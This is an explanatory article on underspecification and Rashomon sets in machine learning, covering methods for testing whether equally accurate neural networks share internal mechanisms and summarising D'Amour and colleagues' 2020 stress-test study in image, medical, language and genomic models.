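# Equally accurate neural networks with different internal mechanisms: underspecification and Rashomon sets

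## What it means for many models to be equally good

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Developers then score the network by how often it is right on held-out examples, which were not used in training. Two networks with the same score can differ in mechanism, the internal computation that turns input into output.

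The easiest way to get two equally good networks is to train twice, changing only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The second run typically ends with different weights and nearly the same score. Whether the two networks also compute differently, and by how much, has to be tested, and researchers have done this in image classifiers, small networks that do arithmetic, and language models. The ideas behind those studies come from statistics and are older than most of the networks.

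### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, contrasted two ways of working with data. In the first, statisticians assume a form for the process that generated the data, fit an equation of that form, and draw conclusions about the process from the fitted equation. In the second, they treat the process as a black box and judge an algorithm only by how well it predicts. Breiman favored the second, and one of his arguments against the first was that different equations often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give very different accounts of the same crime.

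Breiman's main example is linear regression. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five. The analyst usually keeps the one with the lowest error, but many others will generally come within 1.0% of it, on the training data or on a test set. Breiman printed three illustrative equations. Only one variable, the eighth, appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Analysts who chose different equations would disagree about which variables matter, and they could not settle the disagreement by comparing error rates.

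The same thing happened with more flexible models. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error. This experiment is the direct precursor of the seed studies, but it is weak evidence because Breiman described it in only two sentences and did not say how he decided that two minima were distinct.

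Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that someone who fits a model to learn how the data arose cannot determine which of the good models generated them. Breiman's partial remedy was to average many competing models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate. Averaging is less helpful for learning the mechanism, since the average is one more model.

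### The Rashomon set

Later authors turned Breiman's observation into a definition. Choose a class F of models (all linear equations in two variables, say, or all networks of a certain shape), a loss L that the data determine for each model, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss is within the tolerance of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + ε }

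Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define f_best as the model with the lowest training loss. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead compare models to a reference model fixed in advance, such as a rule a hospital already uses. The choice of ε is a judgment. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, argue for a value above zero because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in deployment. They suggest basing the value on the statistical uncertainty in the error estimate.

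For example, let x1 and x2 be standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation 0.98, and let the outcome be y = x1 + noise, where the noise has variance 1. No model can predict y with a mean squared error below 1.00, and the model that outputs x1 achieves this minimum. A model that outputs x2 makes an extra error of x2 − x1, whose variance is 2 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.04, so its total is 1.04. Averaging the two variables halves that extra error and so quarters its variance, for a total of 1.01. With ε = 0.05, all three models belong to the Rashomon set, although one ignores x2, one ignores x1 and one uses both equally.

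| Model's output | Error at correlation 0.98 | Reliance on x1 | Error at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| average of x1 and x2 | 1.01 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| x2 | 1.04 | 1.0 | 3.00 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 1.04 | 8.6 | 3.00 |

The last column gives the errors of the same models, without retraining, on data where x1 and x2 are independent and y still follows x1. Errors that differed by 0.04 on the original data now differ by 2.00. No test on the original data, however large, would have revealed a gap of that size, because x1 and x2 rarely differ by much there.

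The third column shows model reliance, a measure devised by Fisher and colleagues. It is the model's loss after x1 is scrambled across the examples, divided by its loss before. Scrambling keeps the overall distribution of x1 but removes its information about the outcome. A value of 1 means that the model does not use the variable, and a value of 2 means that its loss doubles when the variable is scrambled. For a linear model under squared error, Fisher and colleagues derive the value directly from the coefficients and covariances, and the figures in the table are calculated this way.

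Model class reliance is the range of this number over the whole Rashomon set, from the good model that relies on the variable least to the one that relies on it most. The fourth row of the table shows how easy it is to underestimate this range. Its odd-looking model, which doubles x1 and subtracts x2, predicts y no worse than x2 alone, and its reliance on x1 is 8.6. Someone who had seen only the first three models might have concluded that reliance runs from 1 to 3.

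Fisher and colleagues point out that correlated inputs are a common reason for such wide ranges. They offer a second measure, conditional reliance, which scrambles x1 only among examples with the same x2 and so measures reliance on information unique to x1. The model that outputs x1 has a conditional reliance of about 1.08, compared with 3.0 on the first measure, so it relies heavily on x1 but hardly at all on the information unique to it.

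In 2018, at least, Fisher and colleagues regarded computing the range for neural networks as an open problem, since it requires finding the extreme members of a set that nobody can search exhaustively. Even an exact range would miss some differences in mechanism, because reliance depends only on how outputs respond to inputs. Two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps would have identical reliance on every input, so the range could not distinguish them, although Fisher and colleagues describe it as covering the "explanations, or mechanisms" of good models.

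Whether two networks count as different members of a Rashomon set depends on how the set is defined. Semenova and colleagues define it over functions, although they sometimes calculate with parameters for convenience. Two networks that give the same output on every possible input are then a single member, even if they work differently inside. If the set is instead defined over weight settings, they are two members, but so are two copies of one network that differ only in the order of the neurons in a layer. Neither definition matches the intuitive idea of a different mechanism, which needs a description more detailed than the input-output function but less detailed than the raw weights.

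### How many good models there are, and how far they disagree

The size of a Rashomon set means little on its own, because a larger class usually contains more good models and more bad ones. Semenova and colleagues therefore divide the volume of the set by the volume of the whole class and call the result the Rashomon ratio. For a finite class in which all models count equally, this is the fraction of models that are good. For a continuous class, measuring volume requires a prior distribution, which sets how much weight each region of the class receives. The good models may fill one wide valley of the loss or several separate ones.

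Semenova and colleagues see a large ratio as an advantage, because if many models in a complicated class fit well, a simple model is likely to be among them, under certain conditions on the loss and the classes. This bears on another of Breiman's claims, that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) dispute that claim in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and suggest that large Rashomon sets may explain why very simple models do so well on tabular data, where each column is meaningful by itself. They do not extend the explanation to images, sound or text, where neural networks have the advantage. The ratio is hard to estimate by sampling for a large network, because randomly drawn weights almost never give a good model, so researchers instead train repeatedly and examine the resulting models.

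Good models can also disagree in their outputs. Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity, and they separate it from Breiman's effect, in which models may agree on every prediction and still support conflicting explanations. They measure it in two ways, both relative to a baseline model:

- Ambiguity is the share of examples for which at least one model in the set gives a different prediction from the baseline.
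- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if somebody replaced the baseline with one other model from the set.

On a public data set that records whether criminal defendants reoffended, a linear classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one reversed the prediction for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, at least one classifier of nearly equal accuracy gave the opposite prediction. These figures are exact counts over all linear classifiers, so an analyst who refitted the model a few times might never find the most extreme ones.

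Accuracy limits this kind of disagreement. If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed the errors of the first plus the errors of the second. Marx and colleagues show that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. Two networks that are each wrong on 2% of a test set can therefore disagree on at most 4% of it. Any larger difference between them must be in their confidence, their behavior on unusual inputs, or their internal computation.

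Models that make the same predictions can still differ widely in confidence. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example with 400 data points in which two classifiers make the same yes-or-no prediction for every point, yet one assigns a particular point a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%. Models can also differ in their explanations. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports a finding by Brunet and colleagues that the amount of disagreement between models' predictions is not a reliable indicator of how much their explanations disagree.

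More data removes some of this ambiguity, but not all of it. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) tuned many kinds of model on five public data sets, kept the best three for each, and compared how much importance the models gave to each input. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training examples and became more similar as the sample grew. The study did not include neural networks, which it lists as a case still to test. In the two-variable example, a large sample would establish that x1 predicts slightly better than x2, but the gap would still be 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.05 would still admit both.

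### What a training pipeline returns

A Rashomon set includes models that nobody would ever obtain in practice, whereas *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) studies the models that people do obtain. It calls the whole procedure that takes in data and returns a trained model a pipeline. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally good held-out performance. The Rashomon set depends on the model class, the data, the loss and the tolerance. Underspecification also depends on the training algorithm and its settings, which may produce models mostly from a small part of the set or from much of it.

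The two-variable example shows how the two ideas differ. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear equation, makes no random choices, so the same data always give the same coefficients. With 10,000 examples, the coefficient on x1 would nearly always be within about 0.1 of its true value, 1. The Rashomon set at ε = 0.05 still contains the model that ignores x1, but this pipeline will practically never return it.

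The same model can be fitted with gradient descent instead of least squares. Gradient descent, the method behind neural network training, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step downhill on the loss. Because x1 and x2 are nearly the same variable, the data constrain the sum of the two weights strongly and their difference weakly. The loss curves 99 times more steeply along the sum than along the difference (1.98 against 0.02, the two eigenvalues of the correlation matrix). By the time training has removed 99% of the initial error in the sum, about 95% of the initial error in the difference remains. A run that starts with both weights near zero and stops at this point returns roughly the average of the two variables. A run that starts with all its weight on x2 has hardly moved by then. Both runs have errors within 0.05 of the best possible, but their starting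 weights determine which variable the model uses.

This example only illustrates how an arbitrary choice can survive training, since large networks have vastly more weights and a far more complicated loss. D'Amour and colleagues conclude from experiments on real systems that choices made for convenience, such as the initialization scheme or the schedule of step sizes, can determine how a model behaves in use without affecting its ordinary test score. They detect this effect with stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs chosen to reveal differences that the ordinary test set misses. The last column of the table above is a small stress test. When a pipeline is underspecified, the models it produces vary in their scores on such a test. If they all got worse by the same amount, the likelier explanation would be that the new data pose a different problem from the old.

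Training runs differ even when the developers consider the recipe fixed. The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the training examples. Order matters because the network trains on small batches, and later batches may never fully undo the changes that early ones make to the weights. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. One seed normally controls all three sources of randomness, but a developer can give each its own seed to study them separately.

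Hardware adds variation that a seed may not control. Computers round results, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, and processors that work in parallel do not always add in the same order. The discrepancies begin in the last digits and can grow over many thousands of training steps. Minor settings also add variation, including the step size, the batch size, the scale of the starting weights, and when training stops. Strictly, changing any of these makes a new recipe, but developers often choose them for convenience, and a mechanism that appears at one step size and vanishes at a slightly different one is hardly more robust than one that depends on the seed.

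### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The output, called the neuron's activation, depends on the network's input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each of which feeds the next. A neuron's position in its layer has no meaning across training runs, so there is no particular reason for the tenth neuron in one network to resemble the tenth in another.

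A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in an image or a text being in French. Sometimes a single neuron responds to the property. Often the network represents it as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons, and one neuron then helps represent several features.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is hypothesized to carry out a given behavior. Researchers test the hypothesis by experiment, for instance by disabling everything outside the subset and checking whether the behavior remains.

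The remaining two terms apply to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this list as a summary of the token and its context, which the model uses to compute a score for every possible output token. Each layer reads the current list, computes a result and adds it to the list. This running sum is called the residual stream. A late layer can therefore use what a much earlier one added.

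An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it calculates how much weight to give to the positions it can attend to, which in most language models are the current one and those before it. It then copies a weighted mixture of information from them into the residual stream. Some heads follow patterns that people can describe, such as always attending to the previous token. A layer contains many heads in parallel, and a large model has many layers.

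Researchers who identify a feature, a head or a circuit have nearly always studied only one trained network, because training is expensive and analyzing a network is slow. Madsen and colleagues, who have a commercial interest because they work at a company that builds models designed to be interpretable, stress that such findings may be uncertain even for the network studied. For instance, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Even if the analysis were perfect, the same pipeline could have produced an equally accurate network with a different mechanism from another random seed, so it is unclear what a study of one trained model establishes about any other.

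## How to tell whether two networks work the same way inside

Different weights are poor evidence of different mechanisms, because many settings of the weights give exactly the same function. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The name of this last step is ReLU. The network then outputs a weighted sum of its two units:

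f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

The table gives three sets of weights for this function. Each cell lists a unit's input weight, bias and output weight.

| Network | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 3 | 1, −1, −2 |
| Units swapped | 1, −1, −2 | 1, 0, 3 |
| First unit rescaled | 10, 0, 0.3 | 1, −1, −2 |

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change a network's output because it only changes the order of a sum. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with more than 1,100 digits. Reordering the attention heads within a transformer layer, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged. So does multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10, because ReLU(10x) equals 10·ReLU(x). The same holds for any positive factor. Subtracting one network's weights from another's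 can therefore give a large difference even if one is just a reordered or rescaled copy of the other.

Comparing only the outputs can miss differences in mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of four noisy units with feedback loops and a simple chain without loops. At a fixed delay after the input, their outputs follow exactly the same probabilities, so an experimenter who sets the input and reads only the output at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording one interior unit as well gives expected odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials.

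### Four levels of sameness

Researchers who look inside two networks can compare them at four levels:

- **Individual units:** each neuron or attention head in one network has a counterpart in the other that responds in the same way.
- **Represented information:** corresponding layers encode the same properties of the input, however they spread them over the units.
- **The circuit for a task:** corresponding components, connected in the same way, carry out the task.
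- **The abstract algorithm:** both networks go through the same steps, whichever components perform them.

Suppose network A has one neuron for a property u and another for an unrelated property v, while network B has neurons for (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. No neuron in A has an exact counterpart in B, but the two pairs carry the same information because either pair determines u and v.

Two networks can encode the same information but have different circuits. For example, one might use u for a task while the other encodes u without using it. Networks can also share an algorithm but differ in their representations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of networks trained on group composition, a generalization of addition. The networks all used the same general algorithm, but their specific representations varied with the seed. This pattern is usually called weak universality.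 Strong universality would require the representations to recur too.

### Matching neurons by correlation

The most direct test at the level of units is to run the same inputs through both networks and correlate every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version that pairs up the neurons to maximize the sum of their correlations. Correlation doesn't depend on a neuron's scale, and the pairing doesn't depend on its position, so neither symmetry in the two-unit example affects the result. For attention heads, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) matches attention patterns instead, since token positions mean the same thing in every network.

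A high correlation between two neurons shows that they respond similarly to the tested inputs, but not that later layers use them in the same way. A low correlation shows only that the two neurons do not correspond, and their layers may still contain the same information. For example, if the two neurons in layer A compute u and v, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the two in layer B compute u + v and u − v, the layers contain identical information. Yet every correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B is 0.71 in absolute value, so a researcher who required 0.9 would find no matches.

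The best match out of many candidates also looks good by chance. With 100 inputs and 1,000 unrelated candidates, the highest correlation is typically about 0.3. A researcher can measure this effect by repeating the search on untrained networks, or after shuffling the inputs for one of the two networks. Other similarity scores also have a chance level that needs checking. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compared 32 seeds on each task using a numerical fingerprint of each network's circuit, and found a mean similarity of 0.18–0.20. This is close to the chance level of 1/√d, the typical similarity of two random fingerprints with d entries.

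The same study found that circuits kept changing after test accuracy had jumped. It took a median of 1,250–1,850 further steps for 90% of this later reorganization to finish. Two seeds may therefore differ only because they are compared at different stages of training.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers without pairing their neurons. Let X be a table of activations in one network, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the table for the other network on the same inputs. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

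CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an equivalent description in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). For each network, make a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then take the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The result runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when the inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.

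CKA does not change if someone reorders the neurons, rotates the activation space, or multiplies all activations by one number, so networks A and B above score exactly 1. Rescaling a single neuron does change CKA. If a layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance and a copy of the network multiplies one of them by 10, CKA between the layer and its copy is 0.71, even when the next layer cancels the change.

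Kornblith and colleagues deliberately accept this limitation. They prove that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are input examples, provided the activations have full rank. To test CKA, they trained ten image classifiers from different starting weights and, for each layer in one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best variant of an older method, canonical correlation analysis. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers, so CKA's large advantage may be specific to the image networks.

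CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose two layers share one direction and each also has 20 directions unrelated to anything in the other layer. If the shared direction has ten times the variance of each of the others, CKA is 0.83. Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers of the image classifiers, which had 64 units each, shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes. A high score thus supports the claim that the largest patterns of variation agree, but it doesn't show whether the smaller ones do or which patterns each network uses.

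A low score on centered kernel alignment (CKA) can reflect a difference in architecture. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA may understate the similarity between layers of different types. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) used CKA to compare networks trained on the same task and found that they clustered by architecture.

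Small samples inflate CKA. For two layers of p neurons with independent random activations, CKA on n inputs is roughly p/(n + p). With 500 neurons, that is 0.50 on 500 inputs and 0.05 on 10,000. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable at 10,000 images, while a version more sensitive to small distances needed 30,000. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists and propose a related distance that has one.

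Even with enough inputs, untrained networks are a better baseline for similarity scores than zero, because similar images tend to produce similar activations in a network with random weights. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones.

### Interchange interventions

Neuron matching and CKA are both correlational. An interchange intervention is a causal test of whether part of a network carries a variable. It replaces that part's activations with those from another input, the donor. He et al. apply this to recurrent networks trained to report whether a sequence, read one symbol at a time, contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose the network has read 1, 0, 1 (even) and the donor sequence is 1, 0, 0 (odd). The experimenter copies the activations of some hidden units from the donor run into the original run, then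 lets the network read one more 1. If those units carry the parity of the ones read so far, the network should now answer "even" instead of "odd". The success rate is the share of trials in which the network gives the answer implied by the donor's parity.

A high success rate shows that the chosen units are enough to carry the variable on the tested inputs, while a low rate may mean they carry only part of it. The rate does not show how the network computes the variable. For example, a network that counts all the 1s and a network that flips a single switch for each 1 in the input could both pass the parity test. He and colleagues define circuit size as the smallest number of components whose success rate exceeds a threshold, so comparisons of size between seeds depend on that threshold.

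When the base and donor sequences are random, their parities agree half the time, so an intervention on irrelevant units succeeds in half of trials by chance. Intervening on random sets of units of the same size gives a suitable baseline. Researchers need a stricter control when they search for a mapping from activations to the variables of an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping lets any circuit for a task count as an implementation of any algorithm for it. If the search succeeds equally well on an untrained network, its success is therefore not evidence about what training produced.

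### Cross-ablation

Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution and measuring how much performance falls. In cross-ablation, they find the important components in model A and remove the corresponding ones in model B. Xu (2026) did this in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* with a 51-million-parameter language model trained from six seeds on short stories, some of which required the model to repeat a code word from earlier in the text.

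In the first run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy on the code words from 0.84 to 0.15, while removing four other heads in that layer had no effect. In a second run, Xu identified four heads in the last two layers. Removing the heads at those same positions in the first run did almost nothing. But in the second run, removing the heads at the first run's four positions cut accuracy from 0.53 to 0.25, slightly more than removing the second run's own four heads, which cut it to 0.27.

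Xu concludes from weak evidence that the two runs share the four first-layer heads. The random control for the second run removed heads only from the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have done the same damage. This explanation is more likely, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, which makes the first run's positions effectively a random choice in the second. The table also contradicts the caption of the paper's summary figure, which reports no effect from removing another seed's heads.

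Cross-ablation by position can compare layers, but heads must be matched before they can be compared. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) aligned networks from different seeds to a reference network, then used the reference to predict the effect of removing each of ten components in the others. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.52–0.69. The correlation within the reference network exceeded 0.999, but this is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't show how accurate a prediction could be. Repeating the analysis on one network with fresh inputs would give a more useful upper limit.

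The result also depends on what replaces the removed component's output. Many researchers use zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary and may not be neutral for the network. Alternatives include the component's average output and its output on a different input.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes how the circuit found in a network can depend on whether a researcher corrupts a component in a normal run or restores it in a corrupted run. If the components work in series, corruption finds them all and restoration finds only the last. If they work in parallel, the results are reversed. Two teams could therefore report different circuits for the same network, so a difference between networks trained from different seeds is weak evidence of different mechanisms unless it exceeds the difference between analyses of one model. If removing a component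 has no effect, that result is also ambiguous, because other components may compensate for the missing one.

### Paths between weights

Another method returns to the weights. Starting from networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, researchers move along the straight line between them and measure the loss at each point:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ_A + t·θ_B, for t from 0 to 1

The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the losses at its two ends. The method is misleading for the original and swapped networks in the first table, because there is a large barrier between them even though they are copies of one network. Halfway between them, both units have input weight 1, bias −0.5 and output weight 0.5, so the network computes ReLU(x − 0.5). At x = 2 it outputs 1.5, whereas both end points output 4.

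Researchers reorder one network's units to match the other's before measuring the barrier. If a barrier remains, the networks may really differ, or the search may have missed the best order. To test the search, researchers can scramble a network's units, align the scrambled copy to the original, and see whether the barrier falls to zero.

A low barrier shows that the aligned networks lie in a connected region of good models. It does not show that they work the same way inside, because the test measures only the loss along the path between them. In the regression example of the previous section, there is no barrier between the model that outputs x1 and the model that outputs x2, yet they rely on different variables.

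### Testing for the same algorithm

Sun and Toneva try to detect whether networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They call an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail an "interpretation", and any network that carries it out an "implementation". Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so one test for whether two models share an algorithm generates some. It alters components of model A that don't affect its behavior on the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether A's activations are closer to the altered copy's or to model B's. The distance is the error in linearly predicting each set of activations from the other. The test repeats this with many copies and with A and B exchanged. If the models share an algorithm, each should be closer to its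 own copies only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if each is always closer to its own copies.

To check the test on models with known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting elements. They converted each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and widely varying widths. The training included interchange interventions to keep each variant's internal steps in line with its program. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

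Models built from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the test separated the two broad strategies almost completely and also detected some similarity among the sorting programs.

They then applied it to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in design and training data, which could account for some of the gap. Neither experiment compared ordinary training runs that differed only in seed. Two such runs might share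 an algorithm and still score low if altering unimportant components changes the activations less than retraining does.

The theory behind the test has a similar limit. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations, but the guarantee weakens as the implementations of a single interpretation vary more. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret without a control. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 labels parts of speech with how it predicts the next token in ordinary text, the score over all tokens was 0.48. They used this score as the baseline and counted closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation as similar to the labeling task only because those tokens scored significantly higher.

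## The 2020 underspecification study in vision, medicine and language

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour and 39 co-authors, most of them at Google, compared models using only their outputs, which doesn't require access to their activations. For each of several applications, they built a set of models with nearly identical pipelines, checked that the models scored about the same on ordinary held-out data, and then compared them on stress tests. They released the study in 2020 and published the final version in 2022.

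### The epidemic example

The study opens with a model simple enough to solve by hand. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered, and the number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β·I·S/N − I/D

Here D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, and β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but provide almost no information about β and D separately.

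The settings in the table all give an early growth rate of 0.2 per day. The last two columns follow from the SIR equations.

| D (days) | β | Peak share infected at once | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 6% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 15% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 30% | 94% |

An analyst with only the first weeks of data could not choose between these forecasts, although the highest peak is about five times the lowest. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D. More precise early counts would hardly help, but a clinical estimate of how long people stay infectious would, because the growth rate then determines β.

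### Image classifiers

For the first applied case, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their random seeds. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

The stress test was ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur and pixelation to the same images. Under the strongest pixelation, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 24 times its value on the uncorrupted images. If the runs differed only by independent chance on each of the 50,000 images, the standard deviation of a score near 20% would be at most 0.18 points, so chance cannot explain the spread. Other corruptions separated the runs much less, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points under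 a strong change in brightness. A network that did well on one corruption did not necessarily do well on another, so the runs have no single ranking from fragile to robust.

Larger models with far more training data showed a similar pattern. BiT is a family of image networks that Google pretrained on 300 million images. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned one BiT network on ImageNet 30 times, continuing its training with a new seed each time. Accuracy rose to about 86% on clean images and 55.5% on pixelated ones. The standard deviation fell to 0.8 points on pixelated images, but it was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. Pretraining again from new seeds might have produced more variation, since all 30 networks started from the same pretrained weights.

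### Retinal and skin images

The medical cases used research pipelines, which D'Amour and colleagues had validated only on randomly held-out data. One pipeline detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. The researchers varied only the fine-tuning seed and tested the networks on photographs from five types of camera, including one absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a network assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more among the networks on the new camera than on the ordinary test.

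The researchers also compared two of the networks for calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the actual frequency of disease. The networks' calibration was almost identical on the four familiar cameras but diverged on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera and kept its old referral threshold could therefore refer different numbers of patients depending on the network's seed.

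The other pipeline recognizes skin conditions from photographs. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy within groups of patients with the same skin type varied more. This is weaker evidence than the camera result. Each group contains fewer patients than the whole test set, so its score would vary more by chance alone. In addition, trained laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs, and D'Amour and Heller (2021) acknowledge in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that these labels may contain errors.

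### Gender associations in language models

BERT is a language model that Google introduced in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it from five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on each of two tasks, which gave 100 models per task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. In the stress test, the model rated how similar a sentence about a person in some occupation, such as a nurse, was to the same sentence about a woman and to the same sentence about a man. The researchers then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each occupation. A high correlation means the model's ratings follow employment statistics, although nothing in the sentences justifies this. The second task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, and the researchers measured the same kind of correlation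 in its stress test.

On both tasks, the strength of the correlation varied with the seed and was only weakly related to ordinary test performance, so a developer could not have found the models that relied least on gender by choosing the most accurate ones. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version resembled each other more than models from different versions. Some of the variation therefore came from the pretrained weights.

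### Health records and genomes

Hospital records contain information about how a hospital operates as well as about its patients. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, for example, so the list of tests can predict illness before any result arrives. A model that relies on such patterns may fail in a hospital with different routines.

D'Amour and colleagues studied underspecification in networks that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. They trained 15 networks, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, a component that updates a memory as it reads the patient's record. The stress tests changed the recorded time of day and the set of laboratory tests in the record. Two networks that differed only in seed and were equivalent under ordinary validation changed different numbers of decisions in response,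 and the decisions that changed were mostly different in each network.

The genomic case used linear models rather than neural networks. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. People tend to inherit neighboring variants together, so several variants can be near-duplicates, like x1 and x2 in the regression example. The researchers grouped correlated variants, picked one at random from each group, and repeated this to build 1,000 models. The models performed similarly on British participants, the population used to fit them, but their performance varied more on non-British participants. A variant can substitute for its neighbor only where the two usually occur together, and how often they do differs between populations.

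### Underspecification and distribution shift

Models usually do worse under distribution shift, when the data differ from their training data. This problem was familiar long before 2020. D'Amour and colleagues argue that underspecification is a separate cause of failure, which they distinguish by how results vary across runs.

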